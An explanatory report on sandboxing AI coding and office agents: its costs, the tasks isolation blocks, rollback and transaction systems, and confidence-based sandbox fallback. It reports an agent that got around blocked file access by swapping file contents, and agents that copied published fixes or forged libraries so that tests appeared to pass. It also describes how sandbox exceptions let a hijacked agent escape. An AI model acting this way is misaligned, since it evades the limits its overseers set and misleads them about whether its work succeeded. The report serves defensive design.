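Sandboxes are becoming a large part of what agents cost to run, mainly because models have become cheap. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that processor time and memory for the sandboxes made up 16.4% of the total cost of running a benchmark of command-line tasks with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. An agent needs a computer to run its commands even without isolation, so most of this isn't the cost of isolation. But giving each agent its own sandbox with guaranteed resources means paying for those resources while the agent waits for the model.

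Agache and colleagues estimate that an idle sandbox should cost about 40% as much as a busy one, because it occupies memory but no processor time, and memory makes up roughly 40% of what a typical server costs to buy. This is a 2020 estimate, not a list price, and it assumes that the operator can let other sandboxes use the idle processor. In the 500-second session above, the sandbox is busy for 100 seconds and idle for 400, so waiting would account for about 60% of its cost.

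About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request. When Li and colleagues guaranteed every agent its full allocation, a 64-core server with 128 GB of memory averaged only 23% processor use over six hours.

Operators can save money by promising more capacity than the server has, since agents rarely all need it at once. But when several do, they slow one another down, and an agent trying to speed up a program will get false measurements. Li and colleagues rescored identical solutions on a crowded server, and the scores were on average 77% higher than with guaranteed capacity, though the difference varied hugely between tasks. Their system holds back a command until enough capacity is free. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as fully guaranteeing capacity did, with an average scoring error of 4%. The delay does little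 harm, because to the agent it looks like a slow response from the model.

### Engineering upkeep

Maintenance can also be a serious burden, though it is harder to price than server time. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 base images, 102,171 sets of task files and 103 toolkits that DeepSeek updates often. If engineers packed each combination into a single image, updating one toolkit would mean rebuilding every image that contained it. DeepSeek instead changed its container software to stack the parts as separate layers when a sandbox starts.

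Agents also create work by breaking the systems they run on. After DeepSeek blocked access to some files, one agent tried to reach them by swapping their contents with another file's. This damaged the file system's records and forced it to shut down. Another agent accidentally crashed the kernel by searching every file on the system.

AWS replaces the entire software image on its Firecracker servers for every patch, because updating many machines piecemeal tends to leave them slightly different. AWS moved to Firecracker carefully, but a wrong setting still slowed some customers' programs by stopping the microVMs from reusing website addresses they had already looked up. Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale with Cowork. Besides the startup failures, updates to the virtual machine could break the add-on servers running inside it.

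Individual developers avoid most of this overhead. The sandboxes built into Codex and Claude Code run on the user's own operating system. Anthropic describes its version as low-latency, whereas Cowork's design needed to boot a full virtual machine. OpenAI and Anthropic maintain the software, but the developer still has to keep the allowlist up to date and work out why a command has failed.

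## Which tasks does isolation make harder or impossible?

An agent in a sandbox can fail at an otherwise easy task because the task needs something outside the sandbox. Editing code and running self-contained tests work in almost any sandbox. The agent can run into problems when it needs a package from the internet, a database, the user's login, a desktop program or work saved from an earlier session. The error message often doesn't mention the sandbox, so the agent or the developer may spend a long time fixing the wrong thing.

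### Packages, services and logins

Missing packages are probably the easiest problem to fix. Most projects download their dependencies from public registries such as npm and PyPI, and a sandbox with an empty allowlist blocks those registries. Docker's *Troubleshooting* guide gives a command that allows the registries' domains, followed by one that allows all outbound traffic. Some downloads are harder to anticipate. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran three coding harnesses offline. They had to install part of one, OpenCode, in advance because its search tools download a program the first time an agent uses them.

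Tests often need a database or another service on the same machine. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, each command has its own localhost, the address that programs on one computer use to reach each other. A command can connect to a server it started, but not directly to a database the developer already has running. Docker commands don't work in this sandbox either, so a test suite that starts its database in a container also fails.

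The user's logins are often stored in places that a sandbox is meant to protect. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide to using Claude Code's sandbox on a software project, shows that the resulting errors can be confusing. Git may report a missing private key when the sandbox has only blocked access to the program that holds it. A test that can't reach its own server may report that the address is already in use. After every command, the project now runs a script that recognises such messages and suggests the likely cause.

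Anthropic reports further problems with sandboxing on Macs. Git can't connect over SSH, a common way of logging in to a code server, even when the server is on the allowlist. Command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may reject valid security certificates. Logins that open a browser window fail because the sandbox blocks the messages Mac programs use to control one another.

### Desktop programs and lasting work

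Most sandboxes for shell commands have no screen. *GameEngineBench* (2026) tested coding agents on Unreal Engine, a program for building video games, in sealed Windows containers. The agents could compile their code but had instructions not to run the editor or the tests, so they never saw the game run. They also tried to use the network 274 times and failed every time. The benchmark has no unrestricted version, so it doesn't show how much these limits lowered the scores.

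*SimuVerity* (2026) gives some idea of how much worse an agent can do without an essential program. Its researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 build models in Simulink, an engineering program, on ten tasks that it normally did well. Its average score fell from 78.46 to 7.88 when it couldn't run simulations to check its work. Choosing tasks the agent was good at probably exaggerates the drop. The researchers removed a tool rather than adding a sandbox, but a sandbox that blocked the simulator would have much the same effect.

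When Claude Code controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop and asks permission for each application. A virtual machine with its own desktop would be safer, but it would lack the user's open documents, logins and licensed software.

Temporary sandboxes also make it harder to continue earlier work. The code that claude.ai runs has no persistent workspace and no access to the user's files, which Anthropic presents as a tradeoff for minimizing the damage the code could do. This hardly matters for drawing a chart, but an agent that prepares monthly accounts needs last month's files. The user can upload them again each time, or the provider can keep a folder between sessions, but that folder could also preserve an attacker's instructions.

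### One failing test suite

Suppose a developer on a Mac turns on Claude Code's sandbox and asks the agent to fix an online shop's failing test suite. The suite needs a new package, starts a web server, keeps its data in a database running in Docker and checks prices against an internal company service. The developer fixes each failure as it appears.

| What fails | Quick fix | What a hijacked or mistaken agent can now do |
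| :- | :- | :- |
| Installing the package | Allow the registry's domain | Download and run any package there, or publish the developer's files there if an attacker supplies a login |
| Starting the web server | Let commands use local network ports | Connect to every service on the developer's machine, including any debugger that would run commands outside the sandbox |
| Starting the database | Run Docker Compose, which starts groups of containers, outside the sandbox | Edit the project's Compose file so that Docker opens other folders on the machine |
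| Reaching the price service, because its client ignores the proxy | Run the test script outside the sandbox | Put any command in the script and run it with the developer's full access |

The last fix makes the sandbox almost useless. Claude Code may still ask before running the script, but a developer who reruns the tests dozens of times will be tempted to approve it permanently. The tests then pass, but their results don't show how much protection the developer has given up.

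These changes are easy to underestimate. Apache Magpie says that permission to use local ports adds no outbound destination. The setting does not add access to other computers, but Anthropic warns that on a Mac it opens every port on localhost.

The developer could fix the test suite with less risk. A setup script could install the packages before the agent starts, as in Codex's cloud version. The agent, the web server and a database of invented customers could all run in one disposable virtual machine. A small program that returns recorded prices could replace the internal service, although the tests would then miss any change in the real service. This takes time to set up and maintain, and Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

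### Cowork's reliability and visibility problems

Isolation can also make the product less reliable. When the whole agent ran inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine and the machine failed to start, the user got an error and had no working agent to help. Claude could still reply and help find the problem if the harness ran outside the machine, although it couldn't run code.

Anthropic also had to move local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit inside it. It now treats them like any other software a user might install. This made them more useful, but the virtual machine no longer limits what a malicious or faulty server can do.

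The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from companies' security software. Anthropic let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but admitted that this wasn't the same as live monitoring. A beta test now lets the security software run inside the virtual machine. Before that, a company that required live monitoring might have had to reject Cowork, however well it contained the agent.

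### How much work does isolation prevent?

Nobody has a good measurement of how much everyday coding work a sandbox prevents. Most of the comparisons described earlier used office tasks and older models, and Singh and Srinivasa designed their coding tasks so that security and usefulness would conflict.

Running a coding benchmark with and without the network is a seriously flawed test of how isolation affects an agent. Most such benchmarks use bugs that people have already fixed in public projects, so an agent with internet access can look up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those results held up when the researchers blocked GitHub. Much of that loss of about a third reflects copying rather than work that isolation made harder.

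Other researchers found the same problem. In a study that Dan and colleagues cite, blocking leaked answers turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access because DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of them.

Agents can score very well offline. On the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark, with the network limited to the model provider, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. But the benchmark provides a prepared container for each task and excludes some tasks that the container couldn't grade, including one whose test needed a missing program. An agent would probably do worse in a sandbox that a developer has just switched on and hasn't prepared for the task.

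Benchmark makers also leave out some of the tasks that depend most on a network. Liu and Han dropped eight of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, because checking them required a public web service. Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) built *DoGBench*, a benchmark for writing software documentation, without tasks that needed information from outside the project. They accept that internet access can help with such work, but they blocked it because agents tested on an earlier version had looked up the original change to the project in 31% of runs.

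A better experiment would run the same agent on the same tasks, once with only the sites that hold the answers blocked and once with everything blocked except the model provider. The difference in results would show what the agent loses when it can't download packages or read documentation. For now, published scores are hard to compare. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that none of the benchmarks it surveyed blocked the network with firewall rules or similar controls, and that on SWE-bench, whoever builds the agent decides whether to do so.

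Blocking the network can also lead an agent to produce a fix that only appears to work. Dan and colleagues saw that when agents couldn't download a fix, some altered their local copy of a software library or supplied a forged version. Neither change was part of the patch the agent submitted. If a coding agent did this in ordinary work, its tests could pass in the sandbox and fail on every other machine.

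### More work without interruptions

A sandbox can also increase how much an agent gets done, because people are more willing to leave it alone. The 84% fall in permission prompts that Anthropic reported in October 2025 gives a rough idea of the gain. If the agent works at the same pace, the average time between prompts becomes

1 / (1 − 0.84) = 6.25

times as long. An agent that used to stop every 4 minutes would stop every 25, which is long enough for the developer to do something else.

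The figure measures prompts among Anthropic's own staff, not finished tasks, so other users might gain less. Developers also have to choose the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, since Claude Code's other sandbox mode keeps the usual prompts. Still, an agent can't make progress while it waits overnight for someone to approve a harmless command. For tasks that can be done inside the sandbox, the benefit of fewer interruptions could easily outweigh the occasional blocked command.

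Separate workspaces can also let agents work in parallel without overwriting one another's files. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces computer models of cells and then tests which parts matter. A job took 45.2 minutes on average when each experiment had its own working copy of the code, and 78.5 minutes when all experiments shared one copy, because the agent then had to run them in turn and clean up after each. The success rate was the same. Separate working copies don't protect against malicious commands, but containers would keep the files just as separate and add some security.

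### Limiting each effect of a tool

A sandbox around a whole set of tools usually applies the same limits to every call, so it may block an action the user wants now to prevent a harmful one later. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, EuroMLSys 2026) presents a more selective design that decides on each call according to its effects, such as writing a file or sending data over the network.

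In the main example, a tool saves text to a file but also sends usage data to an outside server, which its description doesn't mention. Before anyone uses the tool, a program analyses its code and lists both effects. When the agent calls the tool, software on the user's side compares the list with a policy for that request. If the user is working on confidential code, the policy forbids sending data, so the software blocks the call.

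The analysis can't determine which file a call will write to, because the agent supplies the file's location only when it makes the call. On its own, the analysis would have to reject every call that might write to the wrong place. So the tool's developer puts a small sandbox around the line of code that writes the file, and each call comes with its own limits, such as "only in the project folder". The analysis checks that the developer has wrapped every effect this way and that the tool can't change the limits.

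Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a version the user intended and a slightly different harmful one.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

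The single sandbox, which used Anthropic's software with a fixed policy, stopped the agent from editing a shell startup file even though the user had asked it to, while the combined design allowed the edit. In another scenario, the agent had copied a settings file containing a secret key into a project and then had to publish the project on GitHub. The combined design could hide that one file and still publish the rest.

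These results are encouraging but very preliminary. The design's advantage in usefulness over the single sandbox comes from one scenario. The researchers replayed recorded sessions and assumed that a correct policy was available for each request, so the test doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks an agent would complete. The prototype also works only with tools written in Rust and relies on developers to change their code. Many tools use Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse, so a version for those languages would probably refuse more legitimate calls.

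### Agents that work together

Isolation should hinder agents most when they depend on one another, but the best-known evidence for this comes from an experiment that didn't confine the agents. In Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), seven agents in a simulated chemistry laboratory could message one another freely, and the researchers tried to make them more suspicious of harmful requests. The survey *Agentic AI Security* nevertheless cites this work as showing that confining agents' interactions limits the spread of malicious prompts but makes collaboration less efficient.

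One of the two defences tested added safety instructions to each agent's prompt. The other, called a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious request safely. With no defence, 76.7% of the simulations ended without the explosion the attacker wanted. The two versions of the instructions raised this to 87.2% and 87.8%, and the two vaccines raised it to 83.3% and 90.0%.

In a separate test of cooperation, agents without a defence accepted 87.1% of unusual but harmless requests, while agents given the two sets of instructions accepted 52.3% and 60.7%. With one version of GPT-4o, acceptance fell from 91.7% to as low as 16.7%. The vaccines left the average acceptance rate almost unchanged, so better security didn't always reduce cooperation. The models date from 2024, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well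 agents work together.

A real boundary between agents would hinder their work more directly. If a coding agent can't receive messages from a testing agent, it won't learn which tests failed unless a person or another program passes on the results. A developer also can't assume that cutting some of the links between agents will make the group safer. *Architecture matters for multi agent security* reports experiments that used six models and varied the agents' roles, their memory and which agents could communicate. The communication pattern that was safest in one environment was the riskiest in another.

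## Can an action be tried in isolation and then kept or undone?

An agent can try an action and then keep or undo it, as long as everything the action changes is inside the sandbox. Database programmers call this a transaction, meaning a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to a series of steps by an agent. The changes become permanent only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise the system undoes the changes it can reverse and compensates for the rest.

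To run a single command as a transaction, the sandbox saves the current state and runs the command in a copy. The agent, a person or an automatic check then inspects what changed, and the sandbox either commits the changes to the real files or rolls them back. Some designs instead run the command on the real files and keep the copy as a backup, which gives the same result unless something crashes halfway.

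### A deletion that can be undone

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a Linux file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user commits them. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Code to run a code formatter whose script also deleted documentation.

YoloFS had saved a snapshot before the command. When the script deleted two documents, YoloFS hid them from the agent but left the originals on the disk. It then showed the agent a list of changes, with two documents deleted and two source files rewritten, though the user's real files never changed. The agent investigated, returned to the snapshot and only then read the script, which it called destructive.

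The researchers ran 11 tasks with hidden damage of this kind. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten. With YoloFS, it undid the damage in eight and accepted it in three, although nobody had told it to look for damage. In one of the three, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original folder, and the agent took this to be normal. The user could still reject the deletion, since an agent can't commit its own changes in YoloFS.

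These projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the damage was easy to spot. After a long session, a user who approves permission prompts out of habit may also commit hundreds of changes without reading them.

Rollback also can't undo a leak, such as a command sending a private key to an attacker during the trial. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before a command reads sensitive files, and a trial still needs the network limits of an ordinary sandbox. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully reverse the harm.

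### Copy-on-write storage

Copying a whole project before every command would be slow and mostly unnecessary. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a bug-fixing agent changed an average of about 0.005% of the data in its files at each step. Copy-on-write storage avoids most of the copying by letting the saved and working versions share data until it changes.

OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, places an empty writable layer over a read-only layer that holds the saved files. Programs read a file from the upper layer if it is there and from the lower layer otherwise. The first time a program writes to a saved file, OverlayFS copies the file to the upper layer and changes the copy. Deleting a saved file adds a marker to the upper layer that hides the original. The sandbox can then undo the changes by discarding the upper layer, or keep them by applying that layer's contents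 to the real files.

OverlayFS normally copies a whole file even if the program changes one line, though some file systems can copy just the affected 4 KB blocks. Layers also accumulate if the sandbox saves after every command, and in tests by Zhong and colleagues, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots. YoloFS avoids this buildup by recording changes in a journal. It took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files after work on the Linux kernel.

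### Running programs and their memory

If an agent has started programs that keep running, undoing its actions requires restoring their memory as well as the files. Suppose an agent changes a web server's settings file and restarts the server. Rolling back only the file leaves the server running with the new settings, because it has already loaded them into memory. Restoring only the memory also causes a mismatch, because the files have changed since that memory was saved.

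A full restore point therefore needs files and memory saved at the same moment. *Planarian* (2026) combines a file system snapshot with CRIU, a Linux tool that writes the memory and open files of running programs to disk. Without saved memory, the system has to restart the agent's programs and repeat its earlier commands, which took 14.2 seconds on average in tests by Dong and colleagues.

Agent products differ in what they save, and users may not realise how much is left out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems in *Safe to Resume?*. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the conversation and the progress of the task but no files. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the coding agent Cline save project files, but this kind of checkpoint generally leaves out running programs and files elsewhere on the machine. E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes, saves files and memory.

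Cline lets users restore the files and the task history separately. If a user restores only the files, the agent's task history may still show that the tests passed, even though the restored code never passed them.

### A small test of rollback

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes the transactional sandbox whose perfect score appears in Rashidi's review. The sandbox directly runs commands that only read, such as listing a folder, and blocks those on a list of destructive commands. For any other command, it copies the project, runs the command and restores the copy if the command reports an error.

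The agent used Minimind-MoE, a model with about 26 million parameters, far smaller than the models people use for coding. The agent ran in a container on a private test cluster, on its own virtual network, with a Python project of about 250 MB. Yan wrote ten scenarios, half of them with errors or destructive commands. Yan reports that the sandbox ran all 20 harmless commands, blocked all 20 on the destructive list, rolled back all 20 failures and kept all 20 valid changes.

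Installing a Python package took 6.51 seconds in the sandbox and 4.69 without it, an overhead of about 1.8 seconds, or 39%. Yan also reports about 1.8 seconds per transaction but gives the percentage as 14.5%. Most of the extra time was spent copying the whole project. If copying time grew in proportion to project size, a 10 GB project would add more than a minute to every such command.

The perfect scores are good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but weak evidence of how much harm it would prevent. Each category had only twenty attempts, too few to confidently rule out a failure rate as high as 14%, and the attempts came from only ten scenarios. The sandbox also relies on the kind of command list that ShellSieve often got around, and a more capable model than Minimind-MoE would find more ways around such a list.

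A more serious weakness is that the sandbox rolls back only when a command returns an error. A command that deletes the wrong files usually finishes without one, so the sandbox would commit the damage, however reliable its rollback is. It probably would not have reversed the formatter's deletion of documentation.

### DeltaBox

Dong and colleagues' DeltaBox makes rollback much faster by saving only what has changed since the last save. For files, it freezes the current writable layer and adds a new one while programs keep running, which ordinary OverlayFS can't do. For memory, it makes a frozen twin of the agent's process that shares the original's memory, and copies a piece only when the running process changes it. To roll back, DeltaBox starts a new process from the twin and switches to the matching file layers. It also writes a copy to disk in the background, in case it has to delete the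 twin to free memory.

The DeltaBox paper tests its system on agents that search for a bug fix by trying several approaches and returning to earlier states. It compares DeltaBox with E2B and CubeSandbox, which save the state of a whole virtual machine.

| System | Average time to save | Average time to roll back |
| :- | :- | :- |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |

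DeltaBox took 9.29 ms to roll back from the copy on disk, which it needs whenever the twin is gone or the agent has other processes or threads running.

Each search involved about 26 saves and 28 rollbacks. At these speeds, they take about 40 seconds in total with E2B and a third of a second with DeltaBox. DeltaBox also saves while the agent waits for the model, so saving doesn't delay the agent. Saving and restoring added 1–2% to the time spent on the model and its actions with DeltaBox, compared with 64–86% with E2B.

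An ordinary coding agent rarely rolls back, so it would gain less. In the earlier example of a 500-second session with 50 tool calls, saving before every call with E2B would add about 54 seconds, a noticeable but bearable delay. Saving only before risky calls would shorten it.

DeltaBox is fast partly because it restores only the agent's processes and the project's files, not the guest kernel or files elsewhere in the virtual machine. If a command changes a system file outside the project, that change remains after a rollback. Different attempts also run side by side in one virtual machine, so they are less isolated from each other than they would be in separate machines.

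### Running the action instead of predicting its outcome

Some safety systems have a language model predict what an action will do, and block the action if the predicted result looks dangerous. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested replacing the prediction with a trial. Their system copies the current state, runs the proposed action in the copy and checks the result against the safety rules. If the action fails the check, the agent has to revise it, and the system tries the revised version the same way. The live environment changes only after an action passes.

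In an example from the paper, an agent tries to publish a report that still contains personal identifiers. The trial reveals the disclosure before anyone outside can see the report, and the agent can remove the identifiers and try again.

The table shows results on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style tasks. Each cell gives the safety score and then the task completion score, both out of 100.

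| Model | No check | Prediction | Trial in a copy |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

All three models were safer with trials than with no check, but trials clearly beat prediction only with Gemini, where safety rose by about 10 points and completion by 1.5. With the other two models, safety scores were almost the same as with prediction, and Qwen completed less of its work.

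One reason that trying an action helps no more than predicting its result is that each trial covers a single action, and Zhao and colleagues found that later actions still broke the rules. For example, reading a confidential file may pass its trial, but the agent may then break the rules three steps later by quoting the file in an email. A trial also reveals only problems that the available safety checks test for.

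An agent can get a high safety score by doing very little, because it then has few chances to break rules. When the researchers deliberately reversed the predictions, so that safe actions looked dangerous and dangerous ones safe, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 while its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini's result is more convincing than a high safety score alone because its completion score also rose.

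Trials are also easier in a benchmark than in ordinary work, because the benchmark's designers can presumably copy every service the agents use. A company's agents may need to use its bank or email its customers, and the company has no way to copy the bank or the customers' inboxes.

### An email that can't be undone

Suppose an agent booking a holiday reserves a hotel and a car, emails the customer a confirmation, and then finds that the flight is full. Restoring the sandbox to an earlier snapshot can remove the agent's record of the email, but not the customer's copy. The agent can only send a correction, and the customer may already have booked time off work.

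*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar booking to explain its system, which handles each action according to whether it can be reversed. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because the agent needs real confirmations to continue and the reservations can be cancelled later. It holds the email in a queue and tells the agent that the message is waiting. If every booking succeeds, Atomix commits the transaction and sends the email. If the flight fails, it discards the email and cancels the reservations, starting with the most recent where one depends on another.

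Cancelling a hotel booking is a compensating action, meaning a new action that offsets an earlier one. It doesn't restore the earlier state the way a snapshot does. The hotel may charge a fee, and another customer may have gone elsewhere because the room looked taken. Some compensating actions can also fail, leaving a person to fix the problem.

One test used 500 emails that should not have been sent. Without protection, the agent sent all 500. It still sent 400 with compensation alone, and 200 with checkpoint restoration and a retry. With Atomix, it sent none, and it delivered all 500 emails in a matching test where sending was correct. Two older methods did equally well once the researchers had written special code for email.

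These results depend on labelling each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled email, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages were sent. Delayed sending also can't help when the next step depends on a reply, because the agent has to send the message to get one. And if a transaction ends with two payments, the second may fail after the first has gone through.

*Cordon* (2026) follows a similar rule. It commits changes only when they pass validation, outside effects are still on hold, and local changes are still recoverable. Once an effect has left the system, Cordon can only record or compensate for it.

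Somebody also has to choose the compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for leaving this choice to a language model, which may invent an action that doesn't reverse anything. It seems safer for a developer to pair each tool with its reversal in advance, such as "reserve" with "cancel". Few agent systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and other state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

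Rollback can cause new harm if it erases the agent's record of what it has done. An agent that paid an invoice after its last checkpoint may pay it again. *ACRFence* (2026) keeps a log of irreversible actions that survives the rollback. If the agent repeats a payment, the system returns the recorded response without paying again. If the amount or recipient has changed, it blocks the payment and shows the agent the earlier one. A language model decides whether two requests match, so the check can be wrong.

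### When the real environment changes before the commit

A trial shows what an action does to a copy, but the original may change in the meantime. Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes rewriting a settings file in its copy while the developer fixes a line in the real one. If the sandbox then copies the agent's version over the original, the developer's fix is lost. Security researchers call this kind of problem "time-of-check to time-of-use", and Rashidi notes that an attacker can exploit it by changing something after the check.

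Locking the file during the trial would prevent the conflict, but everyone else would have to wait while the model runs. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) uses a simpler rule for agents working on competing copies, which is to keep the first copy committed and discard the rest. This suits several attempts at the same bug, where only one fix is needed, but it would waste work if the agents were doing different jobs.

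Atomix records what each transaction has read and what it would change. If an earlier transaction changes any of that information before a later one commits, Atomix cancels the later one and retries it. The reads matter because an agent's decision may depend on data it never edits. For example, an agent might promise a customer the last two items in stock after reading a stock count that is out of date by the time it commits.

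Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four agents that tried to cancel or change the same order. The agents had about five conflicts per run without transactions and none in 100 runs with Atomix. But Atomix detects only changes made through its own connections to tools, so it would not detect an employee's direct edit to the database. For local files, a sandbox can compare the originals with its saved versions just before the commit and block other writers during that time. If anything the agent relied on has changed, it is safest to run the trial again on the new version.

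## Can low confidence decide when to use a sandbox?

A harness can reasonably sandbox an action when confidence is low, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip the sandbox. Developers may still want to skip it for some actions, because isolation takes time and breaks some tasks. In a confidence-based fallback, the harness scores each proposed action. Actions that score above a threshold run directly on the user's machine with the user's permissions, and the rest run in a sandbox.

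Suppose a coding agent is about to list a folder, rerun the tests and delete a folder called build-old. The harness might run the first two commands directly and try the deletion on an isolated copy, because the agent hasn't checked what is in build-old. Only one of the three commands then has the overhead of isolation.

Falling back to a sandbox when confidence is low works only if the confidence score tracks harm. Most confidence scores track something else, such as whether a command will run without an error, and many harmful commands run without errors.

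### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes a command in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it writes a three-token command with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the command's probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Long commands tend to get low probabilities just because they are long. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the tokens. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens at each step.

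*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) compared these measures on 2,411 steps that an agent took in simulated household tasks, using another model to label each step right or wrong. Entropy did best, with an AUROC of 0.71. This means that a randomly chosen wrong step got a more doubtful score than a randomly chosen right one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A good command can have low token probabilities simply because there are several ways to write it. Outside developers also can't see these probabilities for many leading models.

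The harness can instead ask the agent how sure it is. This works with any model, but the answers are weak evidence. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, for using stated confidence to predict which of a coding agent's actions would return an error.

Another option is to have the model propose the action several times and check how often the proposals agree. Mao (2026), in *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, puts the model cost at roughly 5 to 10 times the usual amount. This check also misses mistakes that the model makes every time, such as misreading what a folder is for.

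Grotov and Malykh's own method, Speculative Uncertainty, uses a small second model to assign a probability to each token the agent has written. A simple statistical formula then turns the probabilities from the latest three steps into a score. After training on an agent's past work, the method reached an AUROC of 0.77 on the same coding tasks. A rival method reached 0.82, but it requires the agent's own token probabilities.

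Developers can also train a model to predict harm, using past runs with the harmful steps labelled, as Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) did in *DreamGuard*. Of these signals, only this one predicts harm directly, though the model may miss kinds of harm that its training examples didn't include.

### When isolating an action is worth the cost

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of doing harm, and the harm would cost *L*. A sandbox prevents a share *r* of that loss, and using it costs *k*. Running the action directly has an expected cost of *pL*. Running it in the sandbox costs *k* + (1 − *r*)*pL*. The sandbox is cheaper when

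*k* + (1 − *r*)*pL* < *pL*, which means *p* > *k* / (*rL*).

With illustrative values of $0.02 for *k* and 0.9 for *r*, an action that could destroy $0.10 of work should run in the sandbox only if it is more than 22% likely to do harm. If the action could destroy $500 of work, the threshold falls to about 0.004%, or one action in 22,500.

No known confidence score can detect differences that small. A developer would need about 67,000 harmless runs in a row to be 95% confident that a group of actions does harm less often than that. In practice, when the potential loss is $500, the rule is to use the sandbox every time.

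The formula also needs a probability of harm, but many scores only rank actions by risk. A score is well calibrated if about 2% of the actions it rates at 2% risk do harm. *SafeHarness* (2026) uses a judge model to label each tool call safe, uncertain or unsafe, then converts the labels into risk scores of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.85. Those scores can rank actions, but using 0.15 as the probability in the formula above would sandbox even a "safe" action whenever it could lose more than about 15 cents.

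Good calibration isn't enough either. Grotov and Malykh show that a predictor that gives every action the average failure rate is almost perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish between actions. Their trained score distinguishes between them much better, but its predictions differ from the observed rates by 2.4 percentage points on average. That gap is more than 500 times the threshold for a $500 loss. They warn that the score needs correcting before anyone uses it as a probability.

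The cost *k* should include disrupted work as well as computer time. If a command fails in the sandbox because it needs the network, the developer may lose ten minutes, which costs far more than two cents. The harmless tasks lost in Singh and Srinivasa's strict sandbox also count toward *k*. An early version of the coding agent OpenHands ran every tool call in a container, and *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) reports that this led to corrupted sessions when the agent or its sandbox crashed. The case for a fallback is strongest when isolation disrupts work in these ways.

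But switching between sandboxed and direct execution can also be disruptive. If the agent installs a package in the sandbox and then runs the tests directly, the tests won't find it.

### What an imperfect score is worth

Suppose, again for illustration, that 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and that a score flags 80% of these and 10% of the harmless ones. The harness isolates only flagged actions, and *k* and *r* are as before.

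The score flags 0.8% + 9.9% = 10.7% of all actions and misses harmful ones that make up 0.2%. The expected costs per action are:

- never isolating: 0.01*L*
- always isolating: 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.01*L* = 0.02 + 0.001*L*
- isolating flagged actions: 0.107 × 0.02 + 0.002*L* + 0.1 × 0.008*L* = 0.00214 + 0.0028*L*

The fallback is cheaper than never isolating when 0.00214 < 0.0072*L*, which means *L* is above about $0.30. It is cheaper than always isolating when 0.0018*L* < 0.01786, which means *L* is below about $9.90. Outside that range, a fixed rule that ignores the score is cheaper.

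| Loss from a harmful action | Never isolate | Always isolate | Isolate flagged actions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| $0.10 | 0.1 cents | 2.0 cents | 0.2 cents |
| $3 | 3.0 cents | 2.3 cents | 1.1 cents |
| $500 | $5.00 | $0.52 | $1.40 |

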